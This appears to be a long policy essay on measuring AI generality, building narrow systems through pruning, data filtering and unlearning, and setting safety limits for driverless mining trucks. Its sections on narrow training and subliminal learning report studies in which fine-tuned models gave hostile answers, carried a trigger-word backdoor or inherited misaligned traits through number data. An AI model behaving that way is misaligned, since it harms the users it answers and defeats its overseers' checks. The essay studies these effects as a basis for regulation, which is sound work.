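*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind framework, classifies AI systems on a grid. The rows show performance relative to people: a "competent" system matches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th, and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The two columns are "narrow" and "general". *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a version of the grid in which AlphaGo is a virtuoso narrow system and AlphaFold a superhuman narrow one.

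The grid gives little guidance on which column a system belongs in. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to having only two columns and propose five levels of generality, based on the breadth of tasks an agent has mastered.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed comparison. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it takes its tests from psychology. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew out of a century of research on human test results, divides intelligence into broad abilities. The paper adapts ten of these to machines and scores each out of ten, so a total of 100 means AGI.

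| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on the project's website. Newer models are more capable. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend*, which tracks a combined index of test results, gives 150 for GPT-5 and about 162 for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Those figures cannot be converted into AGI scores, because the index does not measure the same ten abilities.

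*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that psychologists settled the structure of the ten-part score before anyone applied it to AI. A developer therefore cannot pass by excelling at a convenient selection of abilities, as they could with a list of tasks drawn up for the purpose. People still had to choose how to adapt the tests and how much weight to give each one, and those choices have large effects.

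The researchers added up the ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that addition lets strength in one ability hide a total lack of another. GPT-5 scored 57 even though it got zero for storing long-term memories. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would have reduced its total to zero. That would be reasonable for judging whether an AI has the full set of human abilities, but it would be a mistake in a safety rule, because a model with a poor memory can still be dangerous in every field where it is strong.

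Another choice was to leave out physical skills such as movement and touch, so a truck controller would score a few points for vision and reaction time and almost nothing else. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the same psychological theory for a score that gives half its weight to four cognitive abilities and half to sensing and movement, with marks of 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. Suppose the four cognitive abilities count equally, and a truck controller gets 0.5 for vision, 0 for the other three and 1 for movement. Its total is 0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5 × 1 ≈ 0.56. A chat model with perfect cognitive marks and no body gets 0.5. The score was built to compare AI with human cognition, and a law that used it to measure generality would restrict the truck controller before the chat model.

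### Present and latent ability

Any of these scores can change soon after the test. AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, used GPT-3 to write its stories. Players found prompts that made the game do other things GPT-3 could do. The product had one purpose, but an inspector who tested only its storytelling would have missed most of what it could do.

A system's present ability is what it can do now, and its latent ability is what it could do after someone fine-tunes it, writes better instructions for it or connects it to other software. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues draw a similar distinction between actual and potential ability, but their experiments measure only actual ability. In Chollet's framework, a system's scope covers every valuable task it could learn to do well enough, including those it cannot do yet.

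Measuring latent ability requires a budget for changing the system. Let N(B) be the number of tasks a system could pass after the best changes possible within a budget B. If B were unlimited, engineers could replace the truck's network with a chat model, so every system with a large enough computer would count as general. AI Dungeon would count as a game if B were zero. Suppose the inspector of the three systems allows one engineer, a week of work and any software already available.

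| System | Passes now | Passes within the budget | What the engineer can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haul-truck controller | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | Driving at a second mine |
| Protein-structure predictor | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | Designing small proteins, which is not on the list |
| Chat model | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | Running the protein predictor and giving orders to the truck controller |

The chat model can now do two more tasks without learning to drive or fold proteins, because it can operate the programs that do. This typical advantage of general systems makes the gap between the chat model and the others wider than the original test showed. The protein predictor's new ability does not appear in its score, so the inspector would need to record what the engineer achieved as well as count the passes.

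A mine manager choosing a truck needs to know its present ability, but a safety rule should be based on latent ability, because the people it guards against will modify the system. The budget for modifying the system in testing should reflect what those people could plausibly spend. It should be larger for a model whose weights anyone can download than for one kept on its developer's computers, where the developer can watch for attempts to alter it. An ability that developers have removed should still count if cheap retraining restores it.

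A failed attempt to find wider abilities proves little, because the testers may have used the wrong prompt or given up too early. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin make the same point about emergence: unexpected abilities are good evidence that a system is general, but a system that shows none may still have some that nobody has found. They recommend treating a system as general-purpose if it crosses an agreed threshold on any one of their four tests. For a narrow system, the developer should also have to explain why the wider abilities are absent. An explanation such as "We trained it only on road data, and it has no way to read text" is much stronger evidence than a week of unsuccessful prompts.

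### Drawing a line where nature has none

Some critics think attempts to measure generality rest on a mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, calls AGI an illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance. On this view, no scientific line divides AGI from narrow AI, so a law that depends on one will be arbitrary, and governments that look for one will neglect the systems people use.

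Researchers who measure generality mostly accept the critics' premise that it comes in degrees. Chollet calls general intelligence a spectrum, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also treat generality as a matter of degree. Public arguments about AGI support the critics too. Salvaggio's *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (February 2026) described a commentary in *Nature* that declared AGI had already arrived. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* answered no, because AI was still worse than almost all humans at some cognitive tasks. The two sides could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, because one requires broad ability and the other requires no serious gaps.

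But many good laws set limits that have no exact scientific basis. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour saves lives, and drivers know how to obey it, even though a car does not suddenly become dangerous at 51. A limit on generality could work the same way if it were clear in advance and roughly in the right place.

Unlike speed, generality has no standard measure. A truck controller scores close to zero on one measure of generality and higher than a perfect chat model on another. A regulator would therefore have to set both the limit and the method of measurement, including the list of tasks, the pass mark, the budget for modifications and who does the testing. The EU has had to make some of these choices in its legal definition of general-purpose AI.

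The restriction also needs a line between narrow systems and all others, which is far below the line for AGI that the critics attack. Todd denies that current models are AGI but calls them "impressively general", and the commentary in *Nature* goes further. Neither would describe them as narrow, so a regulator could forbid them without settling whether they are AGI.

This makes the inspector's job easier. The maker of a truck controller could declare its task, and the inspector could then test it only on other tasks, within the stated budget. A controller that passes none of those tests is narrow. A chat model sold as a "mining assistant" would pass dozens of them, and so fail the inspection wherever the limit was set. The tests should focus on the abilities that make loss of control possible, such as writing software, persuading people and making long plans, because one of those abilities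 matters more than ten new kinds of driving.

AlphaFold 3 would still be hard to classify. It would pass few tests outside biology, but whether designing proteins counts as a second task depends on how the inspector divides up biology. No measure of generality can show whether it is dangerous, because that depends on which proteins people design.

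## Building a system that is narrow in fact

Tests can miss abilities, so how developers build a system is at least as good a guide to its narrowness as any score of generality. Developers can train a new network on a single task, or they can start with general data or a general model and try to remove whatever the task does not need. Many prefer to start from something general because general models now do most language work better than specialised ones.

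### Training on one task from the start

The developer of a haul-truck controller can start with random weights and train the network only on recordings of roads, loads and obstacles. The controller cannot write software because nothing in its training taught it to. The main difficulty is gathering enough data for the task.

Some skills are hard to learn this way. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, showed why with artificial puzzles. Each puzzle is a string of 0s and 1s, in which four digits are switches and 64 carry data. Each switch has its own group of four data digits. If only one switch is on, the network must work out whether the number of 1s in that switch's group is odd or even. If all four are on, it must do the same for the 16 digits in all four groups combined. It must learn from examples which digits belong to which switch.

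Of 40 networks trained on a mixture of the four simple tasks and the combined one, 27 learned the combined task within two billion examples, and most of those 27 needed fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained only on the combined task learned it within two billion examples.

The likely reason is that the simple tasks are steps towards the hard one. The total is odd exactly when an odd number of the groups are odd, so a network that can already handle each group only has to combine four answers. A network trained only on the combined task must find all 16 digits at once, and there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 digits out of 64, compared with about 635,000 ways to choose four.

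Something similar may explain why general models do so well at specialised work. Planning a month of maintenance depends on arithmetic and reading, which a file of old maintenance plans would teach badly. But Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars do not need to train on a broad collection of text. Their "broad" training also consisted of just four easier versions of the same puzzle. A truck controller that learned to brake and steer before learning to drive a whole route would get the same kind of help and still be narrow.

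### Cutting a specialist out of a general system

The plan to make specialists from a general system goes back to *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. K. Eric Drexler imagined a future in which AI could already improve itself rapidly and nobody could read its contents. Engineers would tell such a system to produce the smallest version of itself that could still learn. ("MDL" stands for minimum description length, a measure of size.) Shrinking the system would tend to remove vocabulary, geography and plans for acting in the world, because they take up space and it can learn without them.

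The engineers would then teach each copy of this nearly empty learner one specialty, such as aircraft design, and control all its training material. They could shrink the finished specialist again to remove its ability to learn. They could also restart it from a saved copy for each job, so that it kept nothing from earlier jobs.

Drexler compares the empty learner to an infant, who can learn any language but starts without knowing a single word. He concedes that a clever learner may infer things nobody taught it, and that engineers will sometimes find it hard to judge how much. The bigger difficulty for supporters of the restriction is that the plan begins with a self-improving general AI, which they want nobody to build.

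Later researchers have worked with ordinary networks. The crudest way to shrink one is pruning, or deleting parts of it. Michaud and colleagues switch off each neuron in turn, measure how much the network's error changes on the task they want to keep, and delete the neurons that change it least. A little more training on that task then restores the lost performance.

Pruning a network to keep one skill can leave parts of others behind, because skills may overlap within the network. Michaud and colleagues tested this on networks that had learned two separate families of digit puzzles. After pruning as heavily as they could for one family, they could often still recover part of the other with brief retraining. The overlap varied a good deal between networks with the same design and training task.

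They had more success when they first trained the network on the wanted task with a penalty for using many neurons:

total loss = L + λ · Σ √(Σ θ²)

Here L is the error on the wanted task and λ is the strength of the penalty. The inner sum covers the weights θ attached to one neuron, and the outer sum covers all the neurons. Because of the square root, the penalty pushes on a neuron's weights just as hard when they are small as when they are large, so it drives the weights of a neuron that the task doesn't need all the way to zero. After applying this penalty, Michaud and colleagues could delete more neurons, and they could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

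They also pruned two more realistic networks, one to recognise only handwritten even digits and the other, Meta's small language model Llama-3.2-1B, to predict only Python code. For a given amount of data, pruning produced better small models than training from scratch. It also beat distillation, in which a student network imitates a teacher. In the language model, though, deleting parts at random worked about as well after repair as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, suggesting that the model had no separate Python region to keep.

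Michaud and colleagues did not test what these two pruned models could still do outside their tasks. Their results show that pruning is an efficient way to make a small specialist, but only the puzzle experiments show that it can make a narrow one. The results also don't settle whether a general model is a large collection of separate skills or a single method that it applies to everything. If it is a single method, a specialist as strong as the original may have to keep most of the original's generality.

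### Leaving data out

Developers can avoid having to remove an ability by filtering out the data that would teach it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A gentler version used a second program late in training to keep harmless documents that the strictest filter would have dropped. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation and did no measurable harm to unrelated abilities. However, developers have to train the filtered model from scratch, so they can't use this method on a model that already exists.

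O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. The filtered models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. One of those safeguards stopped working even when the new training text was harmless. The result is impressive, but each attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, and a determined group could use far more computing power.

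The filtered models had a more basic weakness, because filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read and reason. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the models a passage containing the answer to a question, they used it well, so a search tool could supply much of what the filter took out. None of the defences the researchers tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

Filtering whole documents is also imprecise, because a harmless article may contain a few lines on a forbidden subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about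 1/30. The token-filtered model did little better than chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and it was also slightly worse at biology.

All of this depends on developers recognising which data to remove. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested filtering when developers had labels for only half of their data. The filtered model did as well on the subjects it was supposed to lack as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training.

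Roland and colleagues' own method, GRAM, gives each sensitive subject a small module inside the network. Training on virology, for example, mainly changes the virology module, which developers can later delete. With half the labels missing, GRAM reduced the figure from 85% to 60%. With complete labels, it closely matched filtering in models of up to five billion weights. A single training run could produce five different versions. Roland and colleagues warn that perhaps no method can separate skills that overlap heavily.

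Like unlearning, these methods can make a general model safer but not narrow. Making it narrow would mean removing every subject but one, and nobody could list them all. A builder who wants a narrow system should therefore list the data to include, as Drexler's engineers would, rather than the data to exclude.

### How quickly removed abilities return

Unlearning takes the least compute because developers apply it to a finished model. They train the model to do badly on examples of the unwanted skill while preserving its performance elsewhere. But the unwanted skill is easy to restore. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing token filtering took 13 times as much data as undoing a leading unlearning method.

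Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* why a model's outputs are poor evidence that it has lost a skill. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical, even on Korean text. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A new network that started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

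This suggests a remedy. Developers can unlearn the skill first and then distil the result into a new network, which copies what the teacher does without copying the weights in which the skill is hidden. The cost is close to that of training a model again. To reduce it, Lee and colleagues scramble the old model only partly:

new weights = (1 − α) · old weights + α · β · noise

where α sets how much of the old model to destroy and β sets the size of the noise. The damaged network then learns to imitate the model it came from. At its strongest setting the method resisted relearning as well as perfect filtering did, for 60–80% of the computing cost and with labels for only 0.01% of the data. Those figures come from small models and cleanly separated skills. When Lee and colleagues removed weapons-related knowledge from Google's Gemma-2-2B, its score on a general knowledge test fell by nearly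 5%, perhaps because they could afford only a short repair.

The newest figures come from Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*. They filtered medical documents out of the training data and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, added one that deliberately made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then counted how much medical text it took to bring each model's predictions up to the level of an unfiltered model. These are the results for models with about a billion weights:

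| Method | Medical tokens needed | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1× |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 1.5× |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2× |
| DETER | 2.09 million | 20× |

A hundred thousand tokens, about the length of a short novel, is far less than the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood, but the two teams measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the next token of a medical text. A model can probably improve at that partly by picking up medical vocabulary and style. Neither figure is a general measure of how long removal lasts. DETER's advantage grew with model size, which is encouraging, but two million tokens is still very little text.

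### Narrow training with broad effects

A company might skip all these methods, fine-tune a general model on its one task and sell the result as a narrow system. The model would keep most of its other abilities, and its behaviour might change in ways unrelated to the task.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. When asked a selection of questions that were not about code, it also gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time, such as recommending illegal acts or declaring that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and almost zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call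 this effect emergent misalignment.

Training on secure code did not produce emergent misalignment, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for flaws, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns from the apparent intention behind the answers as well as their content. Stopping the training early did not solve the problem. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also tried different training schedules and found none that clearly avoided the problem while teaching the task equally well.

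A truck controller with no general model inside it has no views about humanity that bad training data could affect. A company that fine-tunes a chat model on sound maintenance records probably has little to fear either, since the experiments used deliberately bad data. But bad data can look harmless. Betley and colleagues cite other researchers who produced the same effect with wrong advice on ordinary subjects such as car maintenance.

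### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can also transmit traits that nobody can see in the data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They threw out anything that wasn't a plain sequence and trained a student model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The researchers call this subliminal learning.

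Students can pick up worse traits too. Cloud and colleagues trained a student on numbers generated by a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but about 10% of the student's answers to neutral questions were still misaligned. Another student, trained on correct worked solutions to school mathematics problems from the same kind of teacher, gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

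The effect appeared only when teacher and student started from the same model or closely matched ones. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose the two begin with identical weights and the teacher takes one small training step. Any difference between their outputs then comes from that step, so training the student to copy the teacher's outputs, on any subject, will almost always move its weights partly in the same direction.

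*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to a model instead of all its weights. It also notes that OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, which makes the experiments on OpenAI's models hard to interpret. The theorem does not depend on LoRA, but it covers only a single small training step and does not show how large the effect will be in practice.

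A builder who distils a specialist should start the student from new random weights, which also makes unlearning last. Partial scrambling is a weaker precaution, because the student keeps some of the teacher's weights. Lee and colleagues tested whether skills return after partial scrambling, but not whether the student inherits the teacher's traits. Pruning offers no such protection, because the specialist is a piece of the original model.

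### Evidence for calling a system narrow

These results suggest what a builder should have to produce before calling a system narrow.

1. A history of the weights and the data. It should state whether training began from random weights or an existing model, and whether another model wrote any of the data. Cloud and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations examine these origins as well as behaviour.
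2. The rule for admitting data, and an estimate of how much got past it. If inspectors check 1,000 randomly chosen documents and find nothing off the subject, they can be 95% confident that less than about 0.3% of the whole set is. In a set of ten million documents, that could still be 30,000.
3. Results on tasks outside the declared one, which the builder should collect after the last change to the weights. If the system can read text, some tests should supply the information it lacks, because a filtered model may need nothing more.
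4. A relearning test. The builder fine-tunes the system and a blank network of the same design on an unwanted skill and compares how fast they learn. If the system learns much faster, it already had part of the skill or the general abilities behind it. The amount of training matters a great deal. Roland and colleagues used about half a million tokens and say that this represents a limited adversary. For a model that anyone can download, the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues used is a more sensible minimum.
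5. If a general model was the starting point, tests of behaviour on unrelated questions. Some should imitate the format of the training data, where Betley and colleagues found misalignment to be strongest. Even these can miss a model that misbehaves only when it sees a particular word, which Betley and colleagues also managed to produce.

A truck controller that began with random weights and cannot read text should meet these demands easily. A mining assistant cut down from a chat model would probably fail the relearning test, because it would learn almost any skill that involves language faster than an untrained network would. Until its builder can show otherwise, a regulator should treat such an assistant as the general model it came from.

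## Setting operating limits and human supervision in mines and factories

A controller that can only drive a truck can still kill someone, so its owner has to decide where and when it may drive, what will stop it and who may restart it. Mines have unusually long experience of these decisions. In July 2026 GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* counted 5,684 driverless haul trucks at surface mines, including some that are equipped to run without a driver but may not yet do so. China had 3,843 of them. Mining Technology put the country's total two years earlier at 562. The thousandth driverless truck that the manufacturer Komatsu put to work carries 290 tonnes, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Mining giant Komatsu reaches 1,000th autonomous haul truck*.

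### What the trucks, the dispatch system and people decide

In a typical fleet, each truck's computer tracks its location, steers along the assigned route, sets the speed within a limit and brakes when the sensors detect something in the way. A central dispatch system sends each truck to an excavator and then to a dumping point, and prevents two trucks from being on the same stretch of road at the same time. People draw the map, open and close roads, set speed limits, let other vehicles in and deal with trucks that have stopped. A controller can also dispatch a truck manually.

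ISO 17757 is the main international standard for these machines. Its first edition, *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017), defines an autonomous machine as one that normally performs all its safety-critical and mining functions without an operator, though an operator may still give it a destination. A semi-autonomous machine works this way for only part of its cycle and needs an operator's active control for the rest. The second edition, *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), is still current and defines autonomous mode the same way. *Autonomous mobile mining plant*, the NSW Resources Regulator's guideline for mines in New South Wales, uses the second edition's definition.

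A driverless haul truck is autonomous under ISO's definition. The restriction on AI needs a looser definition, under which the truck is semi-autonomous because a person supervises it. A law that used ISO's terms and allowed only semi-autonomous machines would ban these trucks, which supporters of the restriction want to keep.

### Writing the operating domain

An operating domain is the stated set of places, conditions and tasks in which a system may run. In Western Australia, a mine operator must send the regulator a plan before introducing driverless trucks. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum, lists what the plan should cover, including the autonomous areas, the system's limitations and how it fails safely. Part of an operating domain for a haul fleet might look like this (the figures are invented).

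| Condition | Limit | Check | Response outside the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Surveyed roads inside the autonomous zone | Satellite position against the map | Truck stops |
| Speed | 40 km/h | Wheel sensors | Truck slows down |
| Road surface | Enough grip to stop within 60 metres | Wheel slip, and an inspection every shift | Controller lowers the speed limit or suspends hauling |
| Communications | No gap longer than two seconds | Timer on the truck | Truck stops |
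| Other vehicles | Only those that transmit their position | Guard at the gate | Controller stops every truck in the zone |

Every limit needs a check that a person or machine can carry out. The code's advice on weather is too vague to check, because it suggests stopping work "during adverse weather" without saying how much rain is too much. Two driverless trucks later collided at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in Western Australia, one travelling at 27 km/h and the other at 14 km/h. Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub* reported BHP's statement that heavy rain had made the road slick.

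A limit based on grip is easier to apply. The distance a truck needs to stop is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the rate at which they slow the truck. Suppose the delay is one second. At 40 km/h (11.1 metres per second), a truck that slows by 2 metres per second every second needs about 42 metres. If rain halves its braking, it needs about 73 metres, which is over the limit in the table. The controller would have to reduce the speed to 36 km/h to bring the distance back to 60 metres.

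Operators can also widen a system's operating domain in steps. EACON Mining Technology's *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations in Western Australia* (2026) describes six converted trucks that started work without safety drivers on the day shift only, while the mine's staff prepared for night work. Starting with the day shift lets the company look for mistakes in easier conditions first.

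### The collision at Jimblebar in 2014

Jimblebar had an earlier accident in 2014. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes it without naming the mine, which Canadian Mining Journal's *SAFETY* identifies. On a night shift, a controller directed a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground.

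A water cart with a driver on board was coming the other way. The driver did not know the truck would turn, and tried to avoid it after realising where it was going. The truck detected the cart, but at about 40 km/h it could not stop in time. The collision badly damaged the truck and slightly injured the driver.

WorkSafe WA blamed poor procedures for planning roads and assigning them in the control system, and listed no software fault among the causes. The mine had changed the trucks' operating domain by releasing the new loop, without telling the people who shared the road. The cart had a display for tracking the truck's path, but the driver was not fully aware of where the truck was heading. The department's code of practice, published the following year, recommends that mines approve every change to the system before making it, test the result and keep a log.

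### Fences, separation and stop commands

Human drivers handle many unplanned problems, so removing them also removes a safeguard. Gareth Topham, a safety engineer at the mining company Rio Tinto, told International Mining that people in mines deal with "degraded modes or unexpected situations" every day. Engineers have to provide other safeguards, and the most important is to keep driverless machines away from people. Excavator operators are a common exception. After a driverless truck hit an excavator at the Goonyella mine, Australia's Mining Monthly explained that excavators needed someone in the cab because no manufacturer had managed to automate loading.

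NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) describes a collision caused by a similar mixture of machines at Wilpinjong, a coal mine in New South Wales, in May 2019. Three bulldozers were pushing earth along marked strips. An operator in a trailer drove the first push in each strip by remote control, and the dozer then worked by itself.

Two geofences, or software boundaries, surrounded the area. The outer one raised an alarm when a vehicle with the right equipment crossed it, but could not stop the vehicle. The inner one stopped any dozer that tried to leave. Neither could prevent a dozer from reversing into a 120-tonne excavator with an operator inside, because both machines were already within the boundaries.

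The mine relied on a bank of earth to keep the excavator away from the dozers, but there was no bank behind the strip where they collided. The excavator's tracking equipment had a damaged sensor, so the excavator was invisible to the dozers' control system and their operator. One dozer pushed the excavator about 1.5 metres sideways and hit it several more times while trying to reach its programmed position. The dozer stopped about 14 seconds after first contact, when its software detected that the tracks were slipping. The excavator's operator was unhurt.

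The mine had earlier considered automatic collision avoidance and decided it was not reasonably practicable. After the accident, it installed a system that stops any dozer within 20 metres of the excavator. It also gave everyone who enters the area a portable device that can stop all the dozers within 400 metres. According to the regulator, the mine no longer needed earth banks in the area after these changes. Keeping them would have been safer, because a bank still works when a sensor is broken.

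An accident in South Africa shows the danger of relying on sensors alone. Impala Platinum had fitted its underground locomotives with devices that cut the drive when two locomotives come close together. In July 2026 one locomotive still ran into another while a crew was putting a derailed wagon back on the track. It was the second fatal locomotive accident that month, and the company halted its Rustenburg operations, which employ about 51,500 people. Daily Maverick's *Implats suspends Rustenburg operations after two fatal locomotive accidents* (2026) reported that the cause was still under investigation. A safety official at the industry's Minerals Council attributed the recent rise in such accidents to human error, including poor maintenance of these systems.

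### When a stopped truck can start again

Under ISO 17757, a controller must be able to use one command to stop every driverless machine they supervise. The machines then enter what ISO calls a halted state and may not move again until an operator intervenes. If a risk assessment shows the need, people on the ground must have a separate way to stop the machines. Suppliers should also state the longest delay before the brakes act.

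A truck can be stationary without being halted in this sense. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes a near miss in which two driverless trucks stopped after a communications trailer failed. Staff believed the trucks had lost contact with the control system and sent two operators to drive them away. The trucks were still connected, but had stopped because the system was keeping a protective zone around nearby vehicles that had lost contact.

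As the operators approached the trucks, someone deactivated the last of the other vehicles. The protective zone disappeared, and both trucks sounded their horns and resumed carrying out their previous commands. One operator got into a cab and took control, while the other moved out of the way.

The trucks had indicator lights that showed their mode, but the operators did not look at them. WorkSafe WA also found that staff could override functions designed as critical safety controls, and that earlier communication problems may have made the operators less alert to danger. The safest fallback would have been for the trucks to stay still until someone deliberately restarted them.

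Driverless haulage appears to be much safer than ordinary haulage. The University of Queensland's *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024) cites an analysis in which the rate of haul-truck incidents at the Jimblebar mine fell by more than 90% over the four years spanning the change to driverless trucks. This figure comes from one mine's own record and covers incidents of all kinds, so it does not show how far deaths or serious injuries fell. Some of the improvement may have come from the better roads and stricter traffic rules that driverless trucks require.

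### A factory robot cell

A robot cell applies the same principles in a much smaller space. Suppose an arm lifts castings from a conveyor and puts them in a cutting machine. A fence surrounds the arm, and opening its gate stops the arm. A light curtain, a row of light beams, stops the arm if anyone reaches through the gap where the castings enter. To restart the arm, a worker has to leave the cell, close the gate and press a button outside.

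The position of the curtain depends on how fast the robot arm can stop. If the arm takes half a second to stop and a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the curtain must be at least 0.8 metres from the danger, plus an allowance for the person's reach. When someone has to work inside the cell to teach the robot a new movement, ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, limits the robot's speed to 250 millimetres per second. The worker also holds a switch that stops the robot when released.

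None of these safeguards requires the robot to recognise a person. They work equally well whether a fixed program or a neural network controls the movements, as long as the stop circuit is separate from both. A mine cannot fence every truck so closely, so it has to rely more on sensors, maps and radio.

### Safety claims about what a system cannot do

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classify the claims that can be used in a safety case. A haul truck's case would rest mainly on what they call an envelope-constrained claim, which is that the truck is safe within its tested limits and moves to a safe state when it leaves them.

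Other claims depend on what a system cannot do. The best known is "actuation-limited", which means that an AI system cannot directly command machinery. A truck controller cannot meet this condition, because its job is to command a truck, but a model that advises dispatchers could. The table shows how this claim and five related ones apply to a mine.

| Claim | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Actuation-limited | A scheduling model suggests routes but cannot command trucks | Inspection of every connection between the model and the trucks, and attempts to send commands |
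| Access-limited | The truck controller cannot reach the internet or the company's accounts | Network inspection and attempts to get through |
| Tool-use-limited | A maintenance assistant can run only approved programs | The list of permissions, and attempts to misuse the approved programs |
| Modality-limited | The truck controller accepts sensor data but no text | Inspection of its inputs and outputs |
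| Knowledge-limited | The truck controller has learned only about driving | Training records and relearning tests |
| Goal-limited | The truck controller cannot give itself tasks or change its own settings | Inspection of what it can alter, and long trials without instructions |

The first four are claims about the controls around a model, and the last two are about the model itself. A dangerous model can satisfy the first four. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out that a case based on controls must therefore also show that nobody will steal the model's weights or modify the system to unlock its abilities. Nobody can check in advance what staff will do over the next ten years, though an inspector can check a network connection in an afternoon.

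An actuation limit also does little to restrict the scheduling model if dispatchers accept whatever it proposes, as the managers did with the superhuman adviser. The evidence should therefore include how often dispatchers reject the model's suggestions and whether they catch bad ones planted by testers.

### What supervisors can and cannot do

The simplest version of the restriction assumes that people supervise each system while it runs. At Wilpinjong, a trainee was controlling three dozers with an experienced operator alongside. The main display showed four camera views from one dozer, with small pictures from the others at the side. The operator had just switched to a dozer that had stopped and begun looking for the fault when another dozer reversed into an excavator.

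As a check on supervision, the software stopped a dozer after 12 passes without intervention until the operator reconnected to it. This ensures that somebody is in the trailer, but not that they are looking at the right machine when something goes wrong.

A controller's attention runs out quickly as a fleet grows. Suppose each truck needs help once every two hours and each problem takes four minutes to resolve. A controller with 15 trucks is busy for half of every hour, so a truck that needs help has roughly an even chance of having to wait. A controller with 30 trucks is always busy and has no time to watch for a truck that is about to cause an accident but has not asked for help.

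Handing over control also takes time. After the Wilpinjong collision, the excavator's operator called for help by radio, found the channel busy and switched to another. By the time the message got through, the dozer had stopped by itself. That took about 14 seconds, in which a truck at 40 km/h would travel about 155 metres.

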